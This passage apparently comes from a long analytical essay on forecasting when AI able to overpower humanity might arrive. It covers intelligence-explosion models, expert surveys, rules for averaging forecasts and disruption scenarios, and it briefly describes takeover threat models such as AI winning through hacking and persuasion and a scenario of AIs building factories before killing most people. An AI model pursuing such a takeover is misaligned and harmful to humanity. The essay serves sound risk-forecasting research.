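The interval is zero if the first fully automated researchers could already overpower humanity. Their large numbers make this more plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer could run enough expert-level AI researchers on its present computers to equal at least millions of top human researchers, if each needed about as much computing power as today's systems. Karnofsky's argument about outnumbering people would start to apply immediately, although he had hundreds of millions of copies in mind, and skill at AI research might not carry over to strategy or deception.

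A negative interval means that minimal menace AI comes before SAR. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking long before it does so generally, which they think could give society more time to respond. But if a few narrow skills are enough to take power, the danger would come sooner, because an AI could be superb at hacking and persuasion while still choosing experiments badly.

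A negative interval is probably less likely than a positive one. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

Forecasters can allow for this by treating early menace as a separate route. Suppose the route through automated research gives a 12% chance of minimal menace by 2028, and an independent route through narrow skills gives 5%. The chance that neither route has produced it by then is 88% × 95%, or 83.6%, so the total chance is 16.4%.

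### The case for a short interval

Once AI does all the research, better AI means more and better researchers, who then build better AI. Davidson has modelled whether this loop could produce an intelligence explosion through software alone.

The result depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, this workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas below 1 each doubling takes longer.

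In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes four months, and reaching minimal menace AI requires ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
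| 1.0 | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years |

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited historical data, and the lowest isn't far above 1. In the table, an error of 0.4 in *r* is enough to turn a two-year interval into an eight-year one.

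The explosion also has to end at some point. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a guess at how far software can improve, based partly on asking people how much more efficient than the brain it could become. In a comment, the author called these limits especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be fair, with more weight on dramatic explosions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also expects growth to level off, at an unknown point. For a minimal menace forecast, the important question is whether AI crosses the threshold before growth levels off, so a limit far above the threshold hardly affects the arrival date.

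The AI Futures Project looks for the same kind of loop in research taste. A shortage of compute for experiments soon limits the gains from faster coding alone, and Lifland recalls that unlimited coding gave a speed-up of only about 15x in the model. The taste loop speeds up if a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste by more than the next tenfold gain requires.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 results, that condition held in 38% of simulations. In the median case, when only taste was improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up to research took 20% longer than the last. Growth in compute and better coding can still make such a takeoff fairly quick, but the median result doesn't support treating a software explosion as the default.

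### The case for a long interval

A shortage of compute for experiments could hold back even an enormous automated workforce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Labour replaces compute easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounts for experiments at the frontier getting bigger. Under that second model, a lab with a hundred times as many researchers but only twice the compute would get roughly twice as much done.

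The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative enough. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might find better methods with more research. But some ideas that work at small scale may fail in the largest models, and there isn't enough data to tell how often this happens.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents came out was 9%. They found that the figure had been rising, and it should rise further as AI takes over the remaining research tasks, so the 9% estimate is fairly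 weak evidence about what happens after SAR.

The length of the interval depends on whether it starts at full automation or slightly before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI, which makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If every task is necessary, cheaper labour on the automated ones soon stops helping much. A forecaster who starts from 99% automation, as in Kwa's model, therefore has to allow time for the last 1%.

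Training also adds time. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can last three months or more, so if minimal menace AI were four generations beyond SAR, training those generations one after another would take at least a year. Developers could shorten this by improving an existing model instead of starting again. When Lifland and colleagues added retraining time to their forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

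Halstead made two further adjustments to the interval from AC to TED-AI. To allow for steps that the model might leave out, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum interval of six months. He also gave each one a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He added the maximum because the model ignores AI speeding up chip design and production, which would make very long intervals less likely.

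Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) similarly argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that if the software loop stalls, AI could still speed up AI progress by improving chip technology and eventually by automating chip production. These loops might start more gradually, but they could become very fast. A failed software explosion is therefore a reason to put more weight on intervals of perhaps five or ten years, rather than to assume that minimal menace AI will never arrive.

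### Broad skills and the physical world

AI could remain better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones even after it automates research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. Progress on narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag behind.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which taught itself board games in hours, with self-driving cars, which have taken more than two decades. Developers had to gather driving data slowly because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs rather than a law of nature. That seems right, but automated researchers would still have to find methods that need less data,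 and the time this takes is part of the interval between automated research and catastrophic capability.

The time needed for physical production is easier to misplace in a forecast. In the AI takeover ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the AIs don't kill most people until 2030. They spend the time in between building robots, factories and power plants so that they can survive without human workers. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors didn't feel strongly about the exact delay, and that humanity had already passed the point of no return by the end of 2027. Those two years therefore come after minimal menace AI arrives, and a forecast should add them only if it sets the threshold at self-sufficiency.

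If AI would need a new technology to win, the interval also includes the time needed to produce it. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI may have to wait for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators. Forethought expects AI to speed up research much more in fields such as mathematics and computer science than in those where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A takeover that relied on hacking and persuasion would avoid most of these delays, but one that relied on a new weapon might not.

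Slow diffusion, the gradual spread of AI through workplaces and institutions, is a weaker reason to expect a long interval. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction for decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the most important adopters are AI labs, governments and armed forces. Labs already use their own latest models and face little regulation. This is a good answer for capabilities that develop inside a lab, but it is less convincing if the AI would need control of weapons or infrastructure, because people would first have to give it that control.

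### Published estimates of the interval

Scott Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) all start from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The "superhuman gap" is the time from there to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though it can be a different AI in each field. Lifland's estimates start from the Automated Coder, and two of them end at superintelligence, which he defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the typical professional.

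| Forecaster | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
| Alexander | The same | AI that could advance technology by a century in one year, if given labs and factories | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
| Alexander | The same | The point of no return | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
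| Lifland (December 2025) | AC | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Lifland (interview, 2026) | AC | Superintelligence | 50% under 2 years, 80% under about 10 |
| Lifland (interview, 2026) | AC | TED-AI | 50% under 1.25 years |

Alexander's case for a fairly short superhuman gap is that AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. But the gap could be longer because there is much less training data from geniuses, and AI that beats experts in some ways may still make idiotic mistakes in others.

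None of these estimates measures the time from SAR to minimal menace AI. The superhuman gap ends too late, because an AI could probably overpower humanity without outdoing geniuses in 90% of fields. It may also start too late, since AI could automate its own research before it can do most office jobs. These differences bias the estimate in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

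Alexander's point-of-no-return gap is a worse substitute, although its name sounds closer. It includes the time AI takes to spread through the economy and government, which the capability may not require. He also calls it a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". He does say AI might reach the point of no return sooner by becoming superhuman at persuasion before it is either widely used or fully superintelligent.

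Lifland's 1.25 years is probably the most useful figure for someone who starts from SAR. It includes the time from AC to SAR and ends at TED-AI, which is probably somewhat above the minimal menace threshold. His median from SAR to minimal menace AI should therefore be shorter, perhaps well under a year. Alexander's numbers suggest more like a few years. The 40%, 35% and 25% in the worked example are a rough compromise between the two, with a median of three years.

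### When early automation goes with a short interval

In the worked example, the length of the interval was independent of the date of automation. If early automation always comes with a short interval instead, a one-year interval always follows automation in 2027, so catastrophic capability has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028. The eight-year interval, which has a 25% chance, then follows only automation in 2033, so the chance of arrival in 2041 is 25%. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which early automation comes with a long interval as often as the probabilities allow.

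| Minimal menace AI by the end of | Independent | Early automation, short interval | Early automation, long interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12% | 30% | 0% |
| 2030 | 38.5% | 40% | 15% |
| 2032 | 52.5% | 70% | 45% |
| 2034 | 64.5% | 70% | 75% |
| 2037 | 92.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 2041 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns both have a median of 2032, but the chance of arrival by 2028 is two and a half times as high in the second column as in the first, and the chance of arrival after 2037 is more than three times as high. A forecaster who publishes only a median hides these differences.

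Early automation and a short interval afterwards probably go together if the same facts affect both. For example, if AI labour is very good at speeding up research, automation arrives sooner and progress afterwards is faster. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of all simulations had a research loop at least as explosive as the one assumed for *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of simulations that automated coding as early as 2027. Some of this difference arises because the forecasters chose correlated inputs, so it isn't independent evidence of a link.

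Slower compute growth, which Lifland and Todd both expect in the 2030s, could strengthen the link. If automation arrived in 2033 rather than 2027, compute would be growing more slowly during the interval, so the automated researchers would have to rely more on better software.

Kokotajlo has suggested that the link might be the opposite, with later automation leading to faster progress afterward. If automation comes late, developers will already have vast amounts of compute, and the first methods that work will probably use it inefficiently. Automated researchers could then make very fast progress by fixing the inefficiency. The argument is reasonable, but Lifland's could also be true, since his concerns the growth of compute rather than the stock.

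The shared causes seem more likely to have the stronger effect, but not by enough to justify assuming a perfect correlation. Averaging the first two columns, for instance, gives a 21% chance of arrival by 2028 and about a 16% chance of arrival after 2037.

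## Eliciting and combining people's forecasts

The models described so far all rely on guesses about their inputs, and forecasters who use the same model can disagree by decades. Another way to estimate the date is to ask many people when they expect the event and combine their answers. The result depends on who answers, what event they have in mind, and how the answers are combined.

### Turning an opinion into a curve

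There are two common ways to ask a forecaster for a probability distribution over when an event will happen. One is to fix the years and ask for the probability that the event will have happened within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. The other is to fix the probabilities and ask for the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.

People forecast differently when asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year, although their answers should trace the same curve. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half of their respondents each question about the arrival of human-level AI. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years among people who named years, and in 34 years among people who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so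 Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. A forecaster working alone can answer both questions and compare. Someone who says "50% by 2035" and then gives a 30% chance by the same year can resolve the contradiction before publishing.

A person's three answers don't specify a full distribution, so the next step is to fit a curve to them. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, which can match two of the answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found a respondent who had put 90% on an event happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve put 99.98% on it. Switching to curves that pass through every answer barely changed the combined forecast, so the choice of curve matters much more for one person's distribution than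 for a large group's.

A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens. Asking people in what year the probability will reach a fixed level has a similar problem, because someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that the event never happens can't give a year for 90%. That may be why some answers were enormous. For one definition of human-level AI, the mean answer for the 90% year was about 457,000 years away, while the median was 50 years away.

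Asking about "never" separately is safer. Suppose someone gives minimal menace AI a 17% chance of arriving by 2030, a 51% chance by 2040 and a 15% chance of never arriving. Dividing the 2030 and 2040 figures by the remaining 85% gives 20% and 60%. The forecaster fits a curve to these results, then multiplies the whole curve by 0.85.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question of this kind. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

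### The LessWrong thread

In September 2020, users of the forum LessWrong drew probability distributions for the date of an existential catastrophe. They used an online tool to spread probability over the years to 2120, assigned the remainder to after 2120, and stated in a note how much of that remainder meant "never". Averaged together, the first eight distributions gave a 19.3% probability of a catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the most likely year.

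These forecasts cover a catastrophe from any cause, so they don't directly estimate when minimal menace AI will arrive. But several people explained how they built their curves, so a reader can infer their timelines for dangerous AI. One started with a distribution for AGI, added a short delay for something like superintelligence to appear, multiplied by about 50% for the chance that it turns out badly, and treated other risks as too small to matter. If someone using that method gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2040, they must have given about a 20% chance that the dangerous AI would exist by then.

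An average can also easily mix forecasts of different events. In the thread, one participant forecast when the point of no return would come, rather than when the deaths that would follow it would occur, and the organisers averaged that curve with the others.

One participant drew a curve with far more risk in the 2030s than in the 2090s, then checked how much evidence that difference would require. Someone who began by thinking the two decades equally likely would have needed evidence favouring the 2030s by seven to one, which seemed like more than the participant had. But applying the same argument to later centuries soon gave an unreasonable curve too, so the participant kept the original one.

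### Researchers, tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues ran the survey for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In autumn 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of them took part, or 2,778 people.

They asked most of the respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

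The medians are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, with median forecasts of 122 years until full automation of labour and about 45 years until high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about occupations and tasks got different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. The people asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when the machines would be adopted despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

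Adamczewski found seven recent papers that cited the survey and reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks and the seventh gave both, so readers have mostly seen the earlier date. He instead treated the two questions as different wordings of the same question and pooled the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Both events will probably come much later than minimal menace AI, because an AI could overpower humanity without being able to wire a house more cheaply than an electrician. The instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption does help.

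Respondents also gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. High-level machine intelligence is already past the likely threshold for minimal menace AI, so adding either delay to 2047 would probably give too late a date.

The survey's published forecasts are also three years old. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

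### AI safety leaders

A more recent survey, from February 2026, covers attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 of whom agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. In the survey, AGI meant AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, again based on feasibility rather than adoption. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033.

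This event is closer to minimal menace AI than the automation of every task is, but it still includes much physical work. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only jobs done on a computer. That adjustment would move the median from 2033 to about 2030 to 2032.

Half of the respondents put their 50% date between 2031 and 2036. This range is the spread of people's medians, though it is easy to misread as a narrow forecast. Each person's own distribution could stretch over decades, and a survey that collects only one or two dates from each person captures almost none of that uncertainty. Likewise, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2035, which is different from giving it a 73% chance.

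The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. That question covers every cause and is about the outcome, so the answers are of little use for estimating when the capability will exist.

### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on earlier questions, and 89 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the AI results.

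The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June. Both projects asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

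| Group | Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These rows are forecasts of deaths, not timelines for minimal menace AI. They leave out a takeover that kills few people and include disasters that people cause with AI. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030. That is probably above the minimal menace threshold, so the last row is close to a forecast of mass death once the capability exists.

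Forecasts like these are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. After the tournament, the superforecasters who answered a further survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Dividing the first figure by the second seems to imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. But the second question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction, and a group's median answers may not be consistent with each other, even if each person's answers are.

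LEAP's AGI question from the spring is closer to what a minimal menace forecaster needs. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists. The standard for each job is lower than TED-AI's, but a dangerous system could exist in a laboratory for years before it met the other conditions. The panel also answered several months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

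*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, contains the published question closest to minimal menace AI. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI spent eight weeks in discussion with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups forecast the year, if ever, by which AI would have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and gained at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median forecast was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

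This is a date for AI actually holding power, so it should come after the capability. It also includes worlds where people willingly hand over power and are glad they did. Still, it shows where the two groups disagree. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. A survey about AGI alone would have missed nearly all of this disagreement.

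Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, is another popular source for AGI dates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports its August 2022 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, which is now useful only as history. Anyone using a newer figure should read the question's rules for deciding whether the event has happened, because "AGI" in the title doesn't specify how capable the AI must be. Forecasts on the same platform can also be hard to reconcile. A participant in the LessWrong thread noticed that Metaculus implied a 7% chance of AI killing more than 95% of people by 2100, while a separate question put all existential risk by then at 2%.

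### When the wording changes the answer

Some wording effects make forecasts logically inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such a catastrophe. The median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Describing how something could happen can make it easier to imagine, and so seem more probable.

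Examples can have an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Experts' estimates may vary less, but a forecaster shouldn't read much into the difference between answers of 1% and 0.1% from people who rarely work with such small probabilities.

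People who report a survey can introduce errors too. In an early LEAP question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described the world in 2030. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this misinterprets the number. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected the wording.

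### Selection and herding

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. This problem is obvious for the safety leaders, since few people spend their careers on existential risk if they think dangerous AI is a century away. For researchers, the bias could go in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract those who are most optimistic about what the field can achieve.

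AI Impacts has decent evidence that its risk figures didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to respond to its survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for their lower participation would move the combined date somewhat earlier.

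Herding is harder to detect. If forecasters copy one another or all rely on the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one forecaster independently gives 1%, another independently gives 50%, and eight more copy the 50%. The ten answers average 45.1%, but the two independent ones average 25.5%.

On long-range questions, the XPT's organisers scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. Participants with high scores tended to give lower risks. That would be a reason to trust the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, but Hadshar notes that there is too little evidence to tell. Superforecasters scored better largely because they were good at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community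 whose members often discuss forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did. They think this is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. But this pattern still means that members of each group could make the same mistake.

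### Averaging probabilities or odds

It makes sense to adjust forecasts to the same event before combining them, because no formula can correct for mixing dates for AGI, superintelligence and extinction. Even after that adjustment, the choice of formula can greatly affect the result.

If one forecaster gives minimal menace AI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and another gives it 50%, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 25.5%.

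The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Suppose one forecaster says 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99 (about 0.0101), and another says 50%, which is odds of 1. The square root of the product of these odds is about 0.1005, which converts to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9.1%. The ordinary average would give the same answer if the first forecaster had about five times as much weight as the second.

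One argument for using odds is that making a small probability even smaller barely changes the ordinary average. In Adamczewski's example, the average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the lower forecaster says 0.1% instead, a tenfold change, the average only falls to 5.05%. The probability implied by the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Another advantage is that if a discovery makes both forecasters double their odds, the geometric mean doubles as well, whereas the odds implied by the ordinary average of 1% and 50% rise only about 1.5 times.

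That sensitivity is a weakness when extreme answers are careless. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, which makes it undefined. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for the chance of full automation within ten years was exactly 0%. Adamczewski had to replace the most extreme answers with milder ones to make the method work, and the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. With limits at around 10% and 90%, the result was close to the ordinary average.

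He chose the median instead, but said he had very low confidence in the choice. For a large group, the median limits the influence of careless answers. But it starts below the ordinary average and later rises above it, so it gives a more confident distribution with less probability on early dates. With only two forecasters, the median doesn't help because it equals the average.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

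The choice of averaging rule became important in 2022, when the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" competed for a prize offered for changing a funder's estimates of AI risk. The essay surveyed people about each step in Carlsmith's argument and combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The geometric mean of odds across these forecasts was 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

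The gap is so wide partly because Carlsmith's argument has several steps. Suppose a step is equally likely to have a 3% or a 33% chance of being true. The arithmetic mean is 18% and the geometric mean of odds is 11%. With two such steps, the chance that both are true is 3.2% by the arithmetic mean and 1.0% by the geometric mean of odds, so the ratio between the two results roughly doubles.

The author described the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might be living in, with a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. A critic pointed out that this alone puts the total risk at 2.66% or more (7.6% × 35%). Someone who accepts those figures can't also believe the overall risk is 1.6%.

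Another critic made the point with a bet. If one of the two forecasters above is exactly right but we have no idea which, the event would happen about 255 times across 1,000 situations like this. A bet that pays $80 if it happens and loses $20 if it doesn't would then gain about $5.50 on average. Anyone using 9.1% would expect to lose about $11 and turn the bet down.

This seems decisive whenever the numbers stand for different ways the world might be. The author replied that they didn't feel strongly about the geometric mean and that their main point was the shape of the distribution. They gave the example of a house where the yearly chance of fire looks like 10%, until a builder explains that it is 50% if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did it. I agree, but until then the owner should still bet using the arithmetic average of the two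 probabilities, weighted by how likely it is that this electrician did the wiring.

Critics also objected to the chain of steps, because one low answer at any step makes the whole product low. If the survey had listed several separate routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, the same method would probably have produced a much higher number.

Averaging odds is easier to justify when forecasters share a view of the world and differ because they have seen different evidence. The critic who proposed the bet agreed, and suggested pooling experts' estimates of a single quantity by averaging odds, then taking the arithmetic mean over any remaining uncertainty.

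Forecasters of minimal menace AI mostly disagree about basic questions, such as what an AI needs in order to win. One may think it needs robots and factories, while another thinks a large population of skilled hackers is enough. Since at most one of them is right, it is usually better to take an ordinary average of their probabilities, weighted by how plausible each view is, than to average their odds. If one forecaster says 1% and the other says 50%, someone who finds the first four times as credible gets 10.8%. That is close to the 9.1% from averaging odds, but the reasoning behind it is explicit, so other people can dispute it.

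The choice may not show up in the median. In this example, the same two forecasters also give probabilities for 2035.

| | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 20% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 80% |
| Arithmetic mean | 25.5% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 50% |

Both rules give a median of 2035, but the arithmetic mean gives nearly three times the chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

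## Separating conditional from unconditional timelines

A conditional timeline gives dates for minimal menace AI on the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts its development. It usually excludes a deliberate slowdown, a major war, loss of the chip supply, an economic collapse, and an earlier catastrophe from another cause. An unconditional timeline includes all of these possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give different dates if only one of them allows for a war or a pause in AI development.

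Published forecasts rarely exclude every kind of disruption. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which doesn't exclude wars or recessions. The AI Impacts question about tasks ruled out major disruption to science, which seems to exclude wars and collapses but perhaps not a law limiting large training runs. A forecaster who corrects either forecast for every kind of disruption will count some disruptions twice.

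Ordinary setbacks can also be counted twice. Training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, through a pandemic, a chip shortage and American export controls, so a forecast that extends this trend already allows for events of that size. Only larger disruptions need a separate scenario. The physical limits on compute growth around 2030 also belong in the conditional timeline, since developers could reach them without anything unusual happening.

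### Mixing the scenarios

To get an unconditional timeline, the forecaster lists scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping, then takes a weighted average:

P(arrival by *t*) = Σ P(arrival by *t* | scenario) × P(scenario)

The sum includes all the scenarios. In the made-up case below, there is a 30% chance of a major disruption in the next ten years.

| | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 10 |
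|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption (70% likely) | 20% | 65% | 85% |
| Disruption (30% likely) | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Unconditional | 18.5% | 56% | 77.5% |

For year 5, the overall probability is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35% = 56%. If the probability rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, the median is 4.0 years without disruption and about 4.5 years overall. The chance that the AI takes more than ten years is 15% without disruption and 22.5% overall.

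The figures for year 2 are close together because many disruptions, such as a war in year 8, would come too late to affect them. Even if the chance of disruption were 60%, the probability for year 2 would fall only to 17%, while the median would move to about 5.7 years. The chance of disruption therefore makes fairly little difference to a forecast for the next two years, unless the forecaster expects a disruption very soon.

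"Disruption" can also cover several scenarios with different effects. The 35% for year 5 could be the weighted average of a deliberate slowdown (15% likely, with a 30% chance of arrival), a war that cuts off chips (10% likely, with a 45% chance) and an economic collapse or other catastrophe (5% likely, with a 30% chance). A war could also cause an economic collapse, so the forecaster has to decide whether to include that combination in one of these scenarios or treat it as a separate one.

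### Why shocks mostly delay

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. Harms's examples include tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, and the discovery that a key chief executive is a criminal. A hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, but by less than firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down.

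Harms uses this distinction to explain why *AI 2027* describes events moving faster than its authors expected. They built the story by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step, so it contains no strange, disruptive events. People who plan building projects this way usually finish late. According to Harms, humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the most likely single story, but the median date is probably around 2030 or 2031.

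Suppose a project will take two years if all goes well, and seven independent events each have a 10% chance of adding a year. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Two years is therefore the most likely duration, since the chance of exactly one delay is 37%. But the project is slightly more likely than not to take longer than two years, because the chance of at least one delay is 52%.

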